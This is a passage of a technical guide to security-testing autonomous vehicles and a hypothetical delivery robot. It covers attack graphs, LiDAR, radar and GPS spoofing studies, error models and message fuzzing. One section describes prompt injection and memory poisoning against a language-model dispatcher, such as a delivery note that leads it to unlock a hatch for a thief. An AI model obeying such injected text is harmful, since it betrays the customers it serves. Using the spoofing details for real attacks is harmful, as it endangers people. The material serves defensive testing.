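Their method also undercounts indirect entry points, the functions that receive outside data from another function. The researchers found no tool that could trace these automatically, so they counted only those they could reach from the main program of each mail server, and none for the FTP servers. This makes the score somewhat too low for an ordinary server, but in a robot it could leave out most of the code that matters, because a planner gets all its outside data, including sensor readings, from other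 functions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Network Attack Surface* that when an attacker must get past several components in turn, adding up the components' scores makes a network with a longer attack path look less secure, even though the attacker has more work to do. If the robot's maker put a checking program between the note field and the dispatcher, that program's own methods would raise the total. The paper instead converts each program's attack surface into a relative probability that the program contains an exploitable unknown flaw, then combines the probabilities according to how the programs connect. One version of the calculation gives 0.384 for Courier and 0.273 for Cyrus. These figures depend on assumed constants, so only the comparison between them is meaningful.

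### Matching a design to known attacks

Unlike a score, catalogues of past attacks can suggest what to try at each entry point, even before anyone has built the system. *Data Driven Vulnerability Exploration for Design Phase System Analysis* (Bakirtzis, Simon and colleagues, 2019) presents a search tool called CYBOK, short for "cybersecurity body of knowledge". An engineer draws the design as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and labels both with keywords for the hardware, software, protocols and entry points. The tool then looks for each keyword in three public catalogues: CVE, which lists vulnerabilities in specific products; CWE, which covers general types of weakness; and CAPEC, which covers patterns of attack.

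A component belongs to the attack surface if the keywords for its entry point match at least one record. The tool then searches for exploit chains, which are paths from the attack surface to a target the analyst chooses. A path counts only if every component and connection along it has a matching record.

The researchers tested CYBOK on the design of a small drone. The tool matched the drone's radio modules to attacks with malformed packets, its satellite receiver to counterfeit signals, its camera to remote commands, and the ground laptop to fake Wi-Fi networks and jamming. It also found an attack chain from the radio that handles images to the main processor, whose failure would end the mission. An engineer can change a keyword, such as the make of radio, and see whether the chain disappears.

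The matches are leads for an analyst to check. An early design is vague, so it produces far more matches than a finished product would, and a carelessly built model can give misleading results. Bakirtzis and colleagues also assume that a component with no recorded attacks is less exposed than one with many, so a radio that no one has studied would look like an improvement. The catalogues can similarly miss weaknesses in how a system makes decisions. The planner weakness that let cardboard boxes stop a simulated car would appear only if someone had recorded it under a matching keyword.

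More recent tools automate more of this work. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the defence company Lockheed Martin that reads network settings, design models, software bills of materials and scanner results, and links them to the same three catalogues. AI agents then search the linked data for promising attack sequences. On a reconstruction of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the agents chose sequences comparable to the recorded one. This is less impressive than if they had found the sequences unaided, because the researchers had to assume much of the network's layout and restricted the agents to techniques attributed to the group behind the real attack.

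### Mapping the trust boundaries of an agent

Product keywords give little information about a language-model dispatcher, whose main weakness is that it reads text from strangers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun map agent attack surfaces by starting from trust boundaries, the places where data or authority passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. They single out the boundary where outside content enters the model's context and the one where the model's output reaches something that can execute it.

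They then separate the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system from those the operator must treat as suspect. The first group contains the model's weights and system prompt, the software that runs and restricts the tools, the store of passwords and keys, the private document index, and the process that fills that index. The second group contains user input, outside content and tool output. In the invented robot, the unlock service would belong to the first group and every delivery note to the second.

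The map groups the entry points by stage: prompts, document search, tools, cloud services, memory, messages between agents, and the supply chain. For each, it lists what the attacker needs and how long the effect lasts. An injected prompt usually lasts for one session, while a poisoned document stays in the index and a compromised plugin can return with every update. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) likewise treats the step from memory to future sessions as a separate trust boundary, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds the step from a public tool registry to the developer who installs the tools. If the dispatcher saved a thief's claim that a neighbour always collects for number 12, the claim could misdirect a parcel weeks after the thief's last order.

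Published attacks cover these entry points unevenly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted 74 papers by eight entry points and found 17 that attack through retrieved documents, five through messages between agents, and none through one of the other six. A tester who listed only the entry points used in known attacks would have missed that one.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose measures that testers can calculate from an agent's logs. The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks the policy at least once. The policy adherence rate is the share of all its actions that comply with the policy. The two can give very different impressions. If the dispatcher took 20 actions in each of 50 scenarios and its only violations were wrongly unlocking the hatch once in each of ten scenarios, its unsafe action rate would be 20% and its policy adherence rate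 99%.

Privilege-escalation distance is the smallest number of steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action. From the note to the dispatcher to the unlock command is two steps, and an independent check of the customer's code would make it three. By default, each step counts the same, so a useless check adds as much distance as a good one. Several other measures describe what happens over time or what an attack costs:

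- **Time to contain** runs from the start of an incident until a person or an automatic switch stops it.
- **Patch half-life** is the time until half of the vulnerable installations have a fix.
- **Out-of-role action rate** is the share of actions outside the agent's assigned role.
- **Cost-exploit susceptibility** is the money an attacker can be expected to make the agent waste over a set period.
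- **Retrieval risk score** is an average of the risk of the documents the agent retrieved, weighted by how much it relied on each.

These are proposals, and the rates depend heavily on which scenarios the tester chooses. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses a measure closer to Howard's count. It defines an agent's attack surface at each step as the number of medium-risk and high-risk tools the agent can see. A second version weights the count by risk, because a plain count treats a money transfer and a calendar change alike. The invented robot's maker could lower both counts by hiding the unlock tool until the robot reaches the customer's door. Hiding it permanently would lower them further but make delivery impossible, so a companion measure records how often the agent can see the tool it needs next.

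## Tracing which inputs can change an action

The inventory lists where data enters the hypothetical delivery robot, but many of these inputs may be unable to affect where it drives or when its hatch opens. The tester therefore follows each input through the software to find the harmful actions it could cause. A diagram helps, because even a small robot has more possible paths from input to action than anyone can remember.

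### Attack graphs in network security

An attack graph shows how an intruder could move through a network. Its nodes are the attacker's gains, such as a password or the ability to send messages on an internal network. Its edges are exploits that use existing gains to get new ones. A thief attacking the invented robot might log in at the maintenance port with a technician's stolen password, reach the internal network and send a forged unlock command. Another thief might reach the same network through a flaw in the camera's software.

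A program can search the graph for all paths to the unlock command and for the smallest set of repairs that blocks them. Changing the stolen password would leave the camera path open, while checking who sends unlock commands would block both paths.

These graphs usually treat a gain as all or nothing and assume the attacker keeps it. This is reasonable for a password, but a false sensor reading may last for a single frame, appear two metres from where the attacker wanted it, or vanish when another sensor contradicts it. A path through the robot's sensors can therefore look complete on an attack graph even though the error would fade before the robot acted on it.

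### The System Error Propagation Graph

To follow errors that can fade or grow, Zhang and colleagues designed the System Error Propagation Graph. It has three types of node:

- **Attack nodes** are things the attacker does in the physical world, such as sticking a printed patch on a sign or firing laser pulses at a LiDAR.
- **Error nodes** are wrong states inside the system, such as a false detection, a wrong position or a bad plan.
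- **Impact nodes** are what the vehicle then does, such as braking hard, hitting something or leaving the road.

The graph is a directed hypergraph G = (V, T), where V is the set of nodes and T is the set of transitions between them. In a hypergraph, one transition can start from several nodes at once, so it can represent, for example, an attacker having to fool both the camera and the LiDAR to hide one object. Each transition has a condition, and an error can pass only if that condition holds.

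The conditions refer to six attributes of the nodes:

| Attribute | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the attacker controls the error | Low, medium, high |
| Continuity | How well the error lasts from frame to frame | Low (one frame), medium (several frames, with gaps), high (every frame) |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults | Low, medium, high |
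| Dynamic target | Whether the victim vehicle is moving | True, false |
| Dynamic impact | Whether the false value changes over time | True, false |
| Distance | How far from the vehicle the error appears | Close, medium, far |

An error normally passes its attributes on to the next error, but a set of rules can change them. If an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity is medium at most. Uncontrolled real-world conditions, such as changing light, limit precision to medium. A tracker can raise continuity from medium to high, and a prediction module can turn a medium distance into a close one. Sensor fusion is a separate transition, and a false reading from one sensor can pass through it only if that reading dominates the combined result.

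Two experts independently draw the graph for each attack, then compare their versions and settle the differences. They can write a condition in ordinary language when the attributes don't cover it. The result is organised expert judgement and doesn't include the probability that an attack will work. The method also assumes a vehicle with separate modules, so it leaves out designs in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering.

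### Two paths from a false object to hard braking

A false vehicle can make a car brake hard through two paths, and their conditions make one practical and the other impractical. The first condition on both paths is that the system still detects the false vehicle after fusion with data from the camera, which shows an empty road.

On the direct path, the false vehicle appears immediately ahead and the planner brakes for it. Hard braking requires a false detection at close range, and the path usually fails at this step. A real vehicle less than five metres away returns a dense cloud of points, but an attacker can inject only a limited number of points across a narrow angle. Newer LiDARs also have protections that make it harder to pass off false pulses as real.

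The longer path starts with a moving false vehicle at medium range, which the detector may miss in some frames. Its medium continuity is enough for the tracker, which bridges the gaps and raises continuity to high. The false vehicle now has the high continuity and changing position that the prediction module needs. The module extends the vehicle's motion into the car's path, which changes the distance from medium to close. This meets the condition for hard braking without the attacker having to put a false object near the car.

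The tester can then measure in the laboratory how steadily the equipment produces the false vehicle, and use a replay through the robot's own software to check whether fusion accepts it and how the tracker handles the gaps.

### Why continuity matters so much

Many trackers start following an object after H consecutive detections and drop it after R consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues took H = 4 and R = 6 from Apollo and H = 4 and R = 40 from a research paper.

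If an attacker can make a false object appear in 80% of frames, and the frames are independent, the tracker would start following the object after about seven frames on average. It would drop the object only after six misses in a row, and the chance of that in any given six frames is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000.

If the attacker instead hides a real object that the tracker is already following, again in 80% of frames, the chance that a given six frames are all misses is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With the 40-frame setting, it is about 0.01%. The same success rate per frame is far more useful for faking an object than for hiding one. Real frames are not independent, since a bad viewing angle can cause many misses in a row, so a tester should replay measured sequences rather than rely on this formula.

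### What the review of 121 papers found

Zhang and colleagues' review also found that researchers had evaluated only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation under sensor fusion. Single-sensor tests can't show whether the other 55 would still work under fusion. Some attackers have designed objects that fool the camera and the LiDAR together, and others have manipulated only the LiDAR so that it dominates the fused result. But if an attacker removes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data and the camera still detects her, the car may stop as usual.

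Another weakness is that researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat this simplified software as a driving system, although real systems switch between algorithms. Earlier researchers fooled a neural predictor found in Apollo, but Apollo uses it only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on lane information. One published attack makes a parked car appear likely to move, but Apollo would not predict the motion of a stationary object. A tester should therefore draw the graph from the software and settings that run on the robot, including the conditions under which each module runs.

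Some errors are also dangerous only in particular scenes. A false object straight ahead has an obvious effect, but late detection matters only if the vehicles are approaching at certain speeds. An attack on the vehicle's position estimate can disturb prediction even when the detector works correctly, because the software uses that estimate to place other objects on the map.

### Twelve paths that few had explored

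The same analysis produced 12 potential attacks that combine errors in underexplored ways. The researchers tried three of them on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real drives, using a published detector, tracker and predictor:

- **Changing an object's label.** They switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and began a new track, which was too short for the predictor to use, so the real car had no predicted path.
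- **Delaying one sensor.** They delayed the LiDAR data by one second. The fused result misplaced some objects and missed a vehicle ten metres ahead.
- **Shifting the vehicle's own position.** They added an error of less than a metre. In one case, the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

In each case, the researchers introduced the error in software, so the trials do not show that an attacker could produce it from outside. The recordings also do not change when the vehicle brakes or steers, so the last steps of each path remain untested. The results do show that the errors can pass between these particular modules, which is enough to justify a fuller test.

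The other nine remain proposals. One would attack satellite positioning and motion sensors together to overcome sensor fusion. Another would place false objects beside the road to exploit an overcautious planner, combining a sensor attack with the same planner weakness that let cardboard boxes stop a simulated car.

### How reliable the graphs are

Fifteen specialists in vehicle security each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, including the paths and their conditions. Only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty, the lowest rating in the study. Most (73%) estimated that an expert could draw a graph for a familiar paper in under an hour.

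These ratings show that the graphs describe published attacks well. The study did not test whether the graphs can predict if an untried attack will work, which is harder. A tester drawing a graph for a new robot would also have no finished paper to work from.

Language models can produce a first draft of the graph. The researchers gave models the full text of each paper and the rules for building it, then judged the results themselves. For the comparison across all the papers, they used GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Every graph had a complete chain from attack to impact. Between 65% and 70% had no structural errors, 25% to 30% had one or two, and at most 5% had more. The errors included invented nodes and links that the paper did not support.

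The model also proposed stronger versions of the attacks. The researchers typically judged 80% to 100% of these sound but didn't carry them out. The model was much less useful for finding mistakes in the human-drawn graphs. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to check each link against the code or a test, since one invented link can add a false path to the graph.

### When a successful attack on one part changes nothing

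Earlier work gives good reason to check every transition. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveys 53 papers on attacks on the AI components of self-driving cars and defences against them. Only 25.4% of the evaluations measured the effect on how the vehicle drives. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the figure was 7.4%. All the drone attacks in an earlier survey had system-level tests. The paper also cites an estimate that a camera attack could succeed in up to 98% of frames without affecting tracking.

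They then tested three stop-sign attacks in a simulator at five speeds, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. Two of the attacks did not make the car run the sign in any of the 45 combinations. The third, which fooled the detector in more than 90% of frames within ten metres, worked only at 10 miles per hour. At higher speeds, the tracker still had a record of the sign from before the attack took effect. At the lower speed, the attack could hide the sign for enough consecutive frames to make the tracker drop it.

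Wang and colleagues found the same pattern a year later, when the published stop-sign attacks they tested caused no violations. The two studies are not fully independent, because the teams shared several members, used the same simulator and tested two of the same attacks. Shen and colleagues compared their simulated detections with those from 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. This supports the simulated camera results but is weaker evidence of how a real car would respond.

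Wang and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on the car's braking and tracker settings. At 35 miles per hour, one of the original attacks caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Gentler braking raises the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car must react while the sign still looks small and is easier to hide. But at 35 to 40 metres, the detector found an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames, so the attack may not explain all of these violations.

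Their pedestrian tests show that the tracker does not always absorb a detection error. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from the detector led the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, even though the pattern's designers had not taken the rest of the car into account. The rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector and speed.

Attackers can also design their patterns for the whole system. A sign of width L at distance D has size s = Lf/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the number of frames showing the sign at size s is proportional to 1/s², so small signs are much more common than large ones. Earlier designers had optimised their patterns as if all sizes were equally common. Wang and colleagues corrected this and, separately, focused on distances at which the car could see the sign and still stop. In the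 cases they tested, the average violation rate rose from zero to 20% with the size correction alone, 28% with the distance change alone, and about 70% with both.

A later review, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026), shows that many attacks do change the vehicle's behaviour. It narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that reported system-level failures. In one of them, an attack that slowed the car's perception caused crashes 95% of the time. The review can't show how often such attacks work, because it excluded papers that ran an attack on a vehicle but reported no system-level failure.

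Its coverage is also uneven. Thirteen of the attacks targeted perception, seven targeted systems in which one model controls the driving, and one targeted prediction and planning. None targeted the learned parts of localisation or control. Eighteen involved cars and three involved drones, so they provide little directly comparable evidence for a pavement robot.

The review distinguishes attackers who cause any wrong output and see what happens from those who choose a particular error because it leads to a particular failure. According to the review, choosing the error is more effective but requires more knowledge of the system. The redesigned stop signs support this claim, which gives testers a good reason to start with the harmful action and work backwards.

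### Choosing which paths to test first

A practical rule is to keep only the paths that the attacker in the threat model could use, sort them by the worst harm they could cause, and sort paths with similar harm by the evidence for their least certain step. Zhang and colleagues' rules include a useful scale for that evidence: demonstration in a full system, demonstration in part of one, simulation, or inference from how the parts work.

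For the invented robot, the list might look like this. The third attacker is an addition to the two earlier threat models:

| Attacker | Path | Harmful action | Least certain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel thief | Delivery note, dispatcher, unlock command | Hatch opens for a stranger | Dispatcher treats the note as an order |
| Saboteur | Boxes beside the route, planner | Robot stops without cause | Planner considers the gap too narrow |
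| Attacker with radio and laser equipment | Forged satellite signal, position estimate, planner | Robot enters a closed road | False position outweighs the other sensors |
| Attacker with radio and laser equipment | False LiDAR object at close range, planner | Robot stops without cause | Equipment produces enough false points |

If the operator is worried only about the thief and the saboteur, the tester should start with the delivery note, because a stolen parcel is worse than a late one. If the operator is also worried about the better-equipped attacker, the tester should start with the satellite path, because a robot on a closed road could injure someone. The boxes should be tested before the false LiDAR object. Both would stop the robot, but simulations suggest the boxes would work, while creating the false object with a close-range laser is difficult on modern sensors.

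Within a path, the tester should begin with the least certain step that is easy to check. For the satellite path, they could replay a recorded delivery with a gradually shifting satellite position and see whether fusion rejects the shifted position. If it does, they can postpone the expensive radio tests and try another kind of shift. A step that several paths depend on, such as the position estimate, is worth checking early.

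If one step of a path fails in testing, the tester should move the path down the list but not remove it. They should record the software version, tracker settings and sensor model that blocked it, because changing any of them could reopen the path. They should also reserve some time for low-ranked paths, since the evidence for a path may be weak only because researchers have not looked for it. A path that passes every separate check still needs to be tested on the complete robot.

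## Testing sensors with false signals

Several paths into the invented delivery robot begin with a false signal. Their least certain step is often whether an attacker could make that signal precise and steady enough to matter. Testers find out in three stages:

1. They aim a false signal at a real sensor on a laboratory bench and record how its readings change.
2. They turn the measurements into an error model, a formula or table that adds the same errors to ordinary sensor data. The model includes the limits they found, such as the largest error or the greatest distance at which the attack worked.
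3. They apply the model to recorded drives or a simulator, then repeat the most harmful cases on a closed track.

The error model makes the third stage practical, because a simulator can run thousands of deliveries without anyone transmitting a signal. But the simulated robot only encounters errors that the model contains, so a mistake in the second stage affects every later result.

### What the tester measures

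| Sensor | Physical weakness | Variables to measure | Common limits on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Added light changes the image, and many cameras record it row by row, so flickering light leaves stripes | Brightness, angle, distance, exposure time | Daylight, movement, narrow viewing angles |
| LiDAR | The sensor may accept another laser's pulse as its own echo | Number of false or missing points, the angle they cover, position error | Random pulse timing, coded pulses, difficulty of aiming at a moving vehicle |
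| Radar | The sensor may accept a false echo | False distance, speed and direction | Direction sensing, the need to match the radar's signal in real time |
| Satellite positioning | The receiver may follow forged signals | Size of the false shift, how fast it grows, time needed to take over | Disagreement with motion sensors, wheel sensors and the map |
| Motion sensors | Sound or electromagnetic interference can imitate movement | False rotation or acceleration, its direction, how long it lasts | Casing, distance, filtering, differences between sensor models |

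Camera test results depend heavily on the surrounding light. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h because sunlight was reflected onto it. They also describe reflective patches that affect sign recognition only when headlights shine on them, so a daytime test would miss their effect.

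A radar echo's direction is harder to fake than its distance or speed, according to *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024). *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) concludes that the attacker's device must be in the same lane as the victim, because car radars sense the direction an echo comes from. That review also describes an experiment that made a Tesla Model S detect a "ghost vehicle". *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers tried five kinds of false-echo attack on a self-driving Lincoln MKZ, including ones meant to cause emergency braking and lane changes. To build an error model from such tests, a tester would also need success rates at each distance and angle.

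Tests of satellite positioning can start from ordinary driving data. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes attack scenarios built from Honda's recordings of drives around San Francisco. Its alarm thresholds come from the largest disagreement observed between the GPS data and the car's other sensors. Such a threshold avoids many false alarms but can miss slow attacks. Suppose a robot uses satellite and wheel data to measure how far it moved each second, and tolerates a difference of 0.3 metres between the two. A false shift of 0.2 metres per second would raise no alarm, yet it would move the position estimate by 12 metres in a minute. Testers should therefore vary how fast the error grows as well as its final size.

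The robot may also use LiDAR to work out its position by matching each scan to a map, and false signals can make it get that position wrong. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance, and introduces a score for how vulnerable each location is. Such attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features until Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, made them work in city streets and indoors. They also detected the attacks by comparing the LiDAR position with motion-sensor data. Because this check relies on the motion sensors, a tester should try attacking them and the LiDAR together.

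### Nine LiDARs on the bench

In the broadest of these bench studies, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested three older and six newer LiDARs. Nearly all earlier researchers had tested the same older model, the Velodyne VLP-16. In 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reported that an attacker could reliably create up to 200 false points on it. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues created more than 6,000, spread over more than 80 degrees, at distances of 2 to 10 metres. About 2,000 points over 15 degrees are enough to imitate a vehicle close ahead.

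The VLP-16 was also the only one of seven LiDARs in the injection tests on which the team could draw a chosen shape. Most of the newer models randomise the timing of their pulses, which scatters the false points. The Livox Horizon registered 19,182 false points, the most of any model, but its random timing spread them with a standard deviation of 26 metres. The Hesai XT32, which appears to code its pulses so that it can recognise its own echoes, registered only 113. An Ouster model registered 28, but this is weak evidence of its security because the team had no laser of the right wavelength.

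Removing an object takes less control than creating one, since the attacker only has to scramble the real points. The team's removal attack worked on newer LiDARs with random timing, but on the XT32 it removed only about 2% of the points in the attacked area. Two years later, a team with some of the same members removed 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector on the same model. A limit measured on the bench therefore depends on the attacker's equipment as well as on the sensor, and the tester should record the date and the equipment with it.

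Lasers and electromagnetic interference can both disturb a LiDAR. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) shows that the interference can affect the sensor's internal circuits, so a bench test that uses only light misses an entry point.

### Turning measurements into an error model

A LiDAR measures distance by timing a pulse's trip to an object and back. A timing error of Δt therefore shifts a point by cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light, so an error of ten nanoseconds moves it 1.5 metres. The point can move only along the line from the sensor, which gives Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues a compact model:

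x′ = x + (r + a + b) · g(x)

Here x is where the attacker wants a point, x′ is where it lands, and g(x) is the direction from the sensor to x. The other three terms are random errors:

- r comes from the LiDAR's random timing, and is zero for the VLP-16.
- a differs for every point in a frame, with a standard deviation of about 10 centimetres.
- b shifts the whole pattern together from one frame to the next, with a standard deviation of about 35 centimetres.

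For a LiDAR with coded pulses, the model keeps only a random subset of the points. In a separate removal model, each real point's chance of disappearing depends on its horizontal angle, because the attack works best at the centre of the beam.

The researchers used the injection model to place a false vehicle 0 to 14 metres ahead of a car in 15 scenes. They tested several detectors, including five copies of PointPillars, each trained on a different collection of recorded drives. The table shows how often three of these copies detected the false vehicle. In this part of the study, the researchers modelled only the error from random timing.

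| LiDAR | Spread of the timing error (standard deviation) | Trained on KITTI | Trained on Waymo data | Trained on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Helios | 1.5 m | 2% | 26% | 100% |
| Horizon | 26 m | 39% | 7% | 100% |
| Pixell | 110 m | 60% | 36% | 100% |

The same detector design was almost immune to the Helios error or completely vulnerable to it, depending on its training data. A tester therefore can't rely on a success rate from a paper that trained the same detector on different data.

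The last column needs a control test. A detector that still reports a vehicle when the points are scattered over a hundred metres may be reacting to noise in general. The study also counted any overlap between a detection and the intended position as a success. Running the detector on random noise alone would show how many of these successes depend on the attack's design.

### Attacks on a moving car

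Bench tests usually keep the sensor still, while a real attacker may have to hit a small target moving at road speed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of attacks on a moving car on a private road. A person drove the car, which had a roof-mounted LiDAR, at 10 to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane. The attack equipment at the roadside began tracking the car from about 110 metres away.

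The researchers used two newer LiDARs with different removal attacks and detectors. The table compares how often the detector missed the pedestrian during attacks at 60 km/h with how often it did so in their runs without an attack:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
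| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres, and a reaction time of half a second adds another eight, so the 20–30 metre band is critical. In that band, the attack on the Horizon made a detector that had never missed the pedestrian miss almost every time. The attack on the Hesai AT128 hid the pedestrian at longer range but had no measurable effect in this band, where its 50% success rate was no higher than the detector's miss rate without an attack. The researchers attribute the drop at this distance mainly to their equipment failing to pick up the LiDAR's pulses.

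These percentages also rest on little data. At 60 km/h, a car covers ten metres in 0.6 seconds, which is about six frames at ten frames a second. With four drives at each speed, each attack figure in the table comes from roughly 24 frames.

The results for cars don't carry over directly to a pavement robot, which can stop within a metre or two. At 10 km/h and less than ten metres from the pedestrian, the Horizon's detector missed the pedestrian in 59% of frames under attack and 50% without an attack. Anyone testing the hypothetical robot would need new measurements at short range, and probably a better detector.

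### Replaying the errors in recorded drives

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) applied measured error rates to 195 recorded drives from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They tested nine detectors, alternating 32 normal frames with 32 attacked frames. In the hardest injection setting, a false parked vehicle made of 500 to 1,000 points fooled the detectors in 32% to 54% of attacked frames. The removal attack hid a real vehicle in 94% to 100% of frames when it erased every point in a 20-degree sector, and in 50% to 77% when it erased 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector. This fits the road tests, in which an attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

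Detectors that performed better on ordinary drives generally resisted removal attacks better but accepted false vehicles more often. They may accept false vehicles because developers often train detectors by pasting vehicles from one recording into another, which closely resembles an injection attack.

A detection counted only if its box overlapped the correct one by at least 70% (the shared area divided by the combined area). This threshold makes it harder for an attack to be scored as creating a false vehicle and easier for it to be scored as hiding a real one. A detector that placed a box slightly off a real car would count as having missed it, though the robot would probably still stop. The removal rates also include only frames in which the simulated attack fired, so they overstate how much of the time an attacker could hide a vehicle.

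The error model has two further weaknesses. Its point-removal rates match those measured on the AT128 LiDAR, but the recordings come from Waymo's own LiDARs. It also treats the removal attack's success in each frame as independent, as if a failure in one frame did not make a failure in the next more likely. Zhang, Panse and colleagues leave it to future work to check the results with real attack equipment.

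### How many frames in a row

The assumption about separate frames matters because trackers ignore brief errors. Suppose the invented robot's tracker accepts an object only after detecting it in five frames in a row, and a false object is detected in 80% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of detecting it in all five frames of a given run is 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 90% per frame, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

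An attacker can usually wait for five good frames in a row. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one such run within 20 frames, or two seconds for many LiDARs, is about 92%.

Real frames are not independent, and attacks with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Equipment that fails on every fifth frame succeeds on 80% of frames but never on five in a row. Equipment that repeatedly works for eight seconds and then loses its aim for two also succeeds on 80%, but it succeeds on every frame in about 76% of runs of five frames.

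Failures can cluster for reasons other than a bad viewing angle. Equipment that loses track of a vehicle may need several frames to find it again, and some detectors combine several frames. When Zhang, Panse and colleagues attacked a detector that combines four frames, it missed the target about 47% of the time after one attacked frame and 90% after four. It still missed the target about 15% of the time in the next clean frame. Replaying the measured sequences preserves these clusters.

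### Simulating an emergency brake

Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, built a simulator for a car with automatic emergency braking, radar, cameras and LiDAR. They used a safety analysis to decide which attacks to simulate. They wrote five safety rules, one of which requires the car to brake in time for the nearest object ahead. They listed 21 control actions that could break the rules, such as braking too late, and 15 ways these could arise. Matching those with 11 types of sensor attack produced 102 attack scenarios. The simulator could place them in 278 driving scenarios based on Japanese and European car safety tests.

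In all the published examples, a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles in front of a car travelling at 25 km/h, while an attacker ahead jams the car's radar. With radar alone, the car was more likely to hit the pedestrian when the jammer was closer or stronger. In one case, the jammer was 30 metres away and its signal was as strong as the car's own. The radar detected the pedestrian only when the distance between them and the car was close to zero, and the car crashed. When the researchers added the camera, the car stopped safely. This shows that a second sensor helps when only the first is attacked, but not that the car can withstand an attack on both.

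They also changed the tracker. One version accepted an object after two detections in two readings, and the other required nine in twelve. The faster tracker led to fewer crashes but sometimes braked too early. The delay helps explain the difference, since at ten readings a second, a car at 25 km/h travels 1.4 metres during two readings and more than six during nine. A stricter tracker rejects more false objects, but it also gives someone hiding a real object more time. The tester should therefore run injection and removal attacks on the same settings.

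The researchers took the simulation to be valid because a closer or stronger jammer had the expected effect. This is a useful basic check, but a simulator could get the direction of the effect right and still get the distances badly wrong. Comparing a few simulated runs with runs of a real car would test the distances.

### Closing the loop on a track

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's own software drives, so its reactions change what the sensors detect next. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran such tests on a small self-driving vehicle with Autoware software and an older LiDAR. The vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car under the removal attack. When the researchers injected a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed still throughout the attack.

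The removal test ran at only 5 km/h for safety, and the vehicle detected objects by grouping nearby LiDAR points. The tests show that a false signal can cause a harmful action, but not how often it would do so at 60 km/h on a newer system that also uses cameras.

The tester should also record whether the vehicle notices the attack. After a removal attack, the affected points are close to random noise, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that they contain too little structure to recover the original scene. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues argue that such noise should be easy to detect, and suggest that a car could respond by slowing down. If the invented robot instead stopped for more than 60 seconds, it would protect pedestrians but break its rule against stopping without cause. A saboteur could then achieve their goal without hiding or faking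 any objects.

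## Fuzzing the software and the messages between modules

An attacker who can send messages inside a robot, or over its control link, can send a false position or an unlock command directly, without having to fool a sensor. Testers look for these weaknesses with methods from network protocol fuzzing. As with a robot's other inputs, a message may be well formed and dangerous without crashing the software.

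### What a message fuzzer has to get right

A network protocol sets the format of each message and the order in which messages may arrive. MAVLink, the protocol that connects many drones to their ground stations, includes a checksum in each packet. If a fuzzer changes a byte without recalculating the checksum, the drone discards the packet. Order matters too, because a drone with no stored mission will refuse a command to start one.

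Operators use MAVLink to upload missions, mark no-fly zones and change settings, so it is a valuable entry point for attackers. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes earlier tests on real equipment in which injected messages could compromise a drone in flight because the link was neither encrypted nor authenticated.

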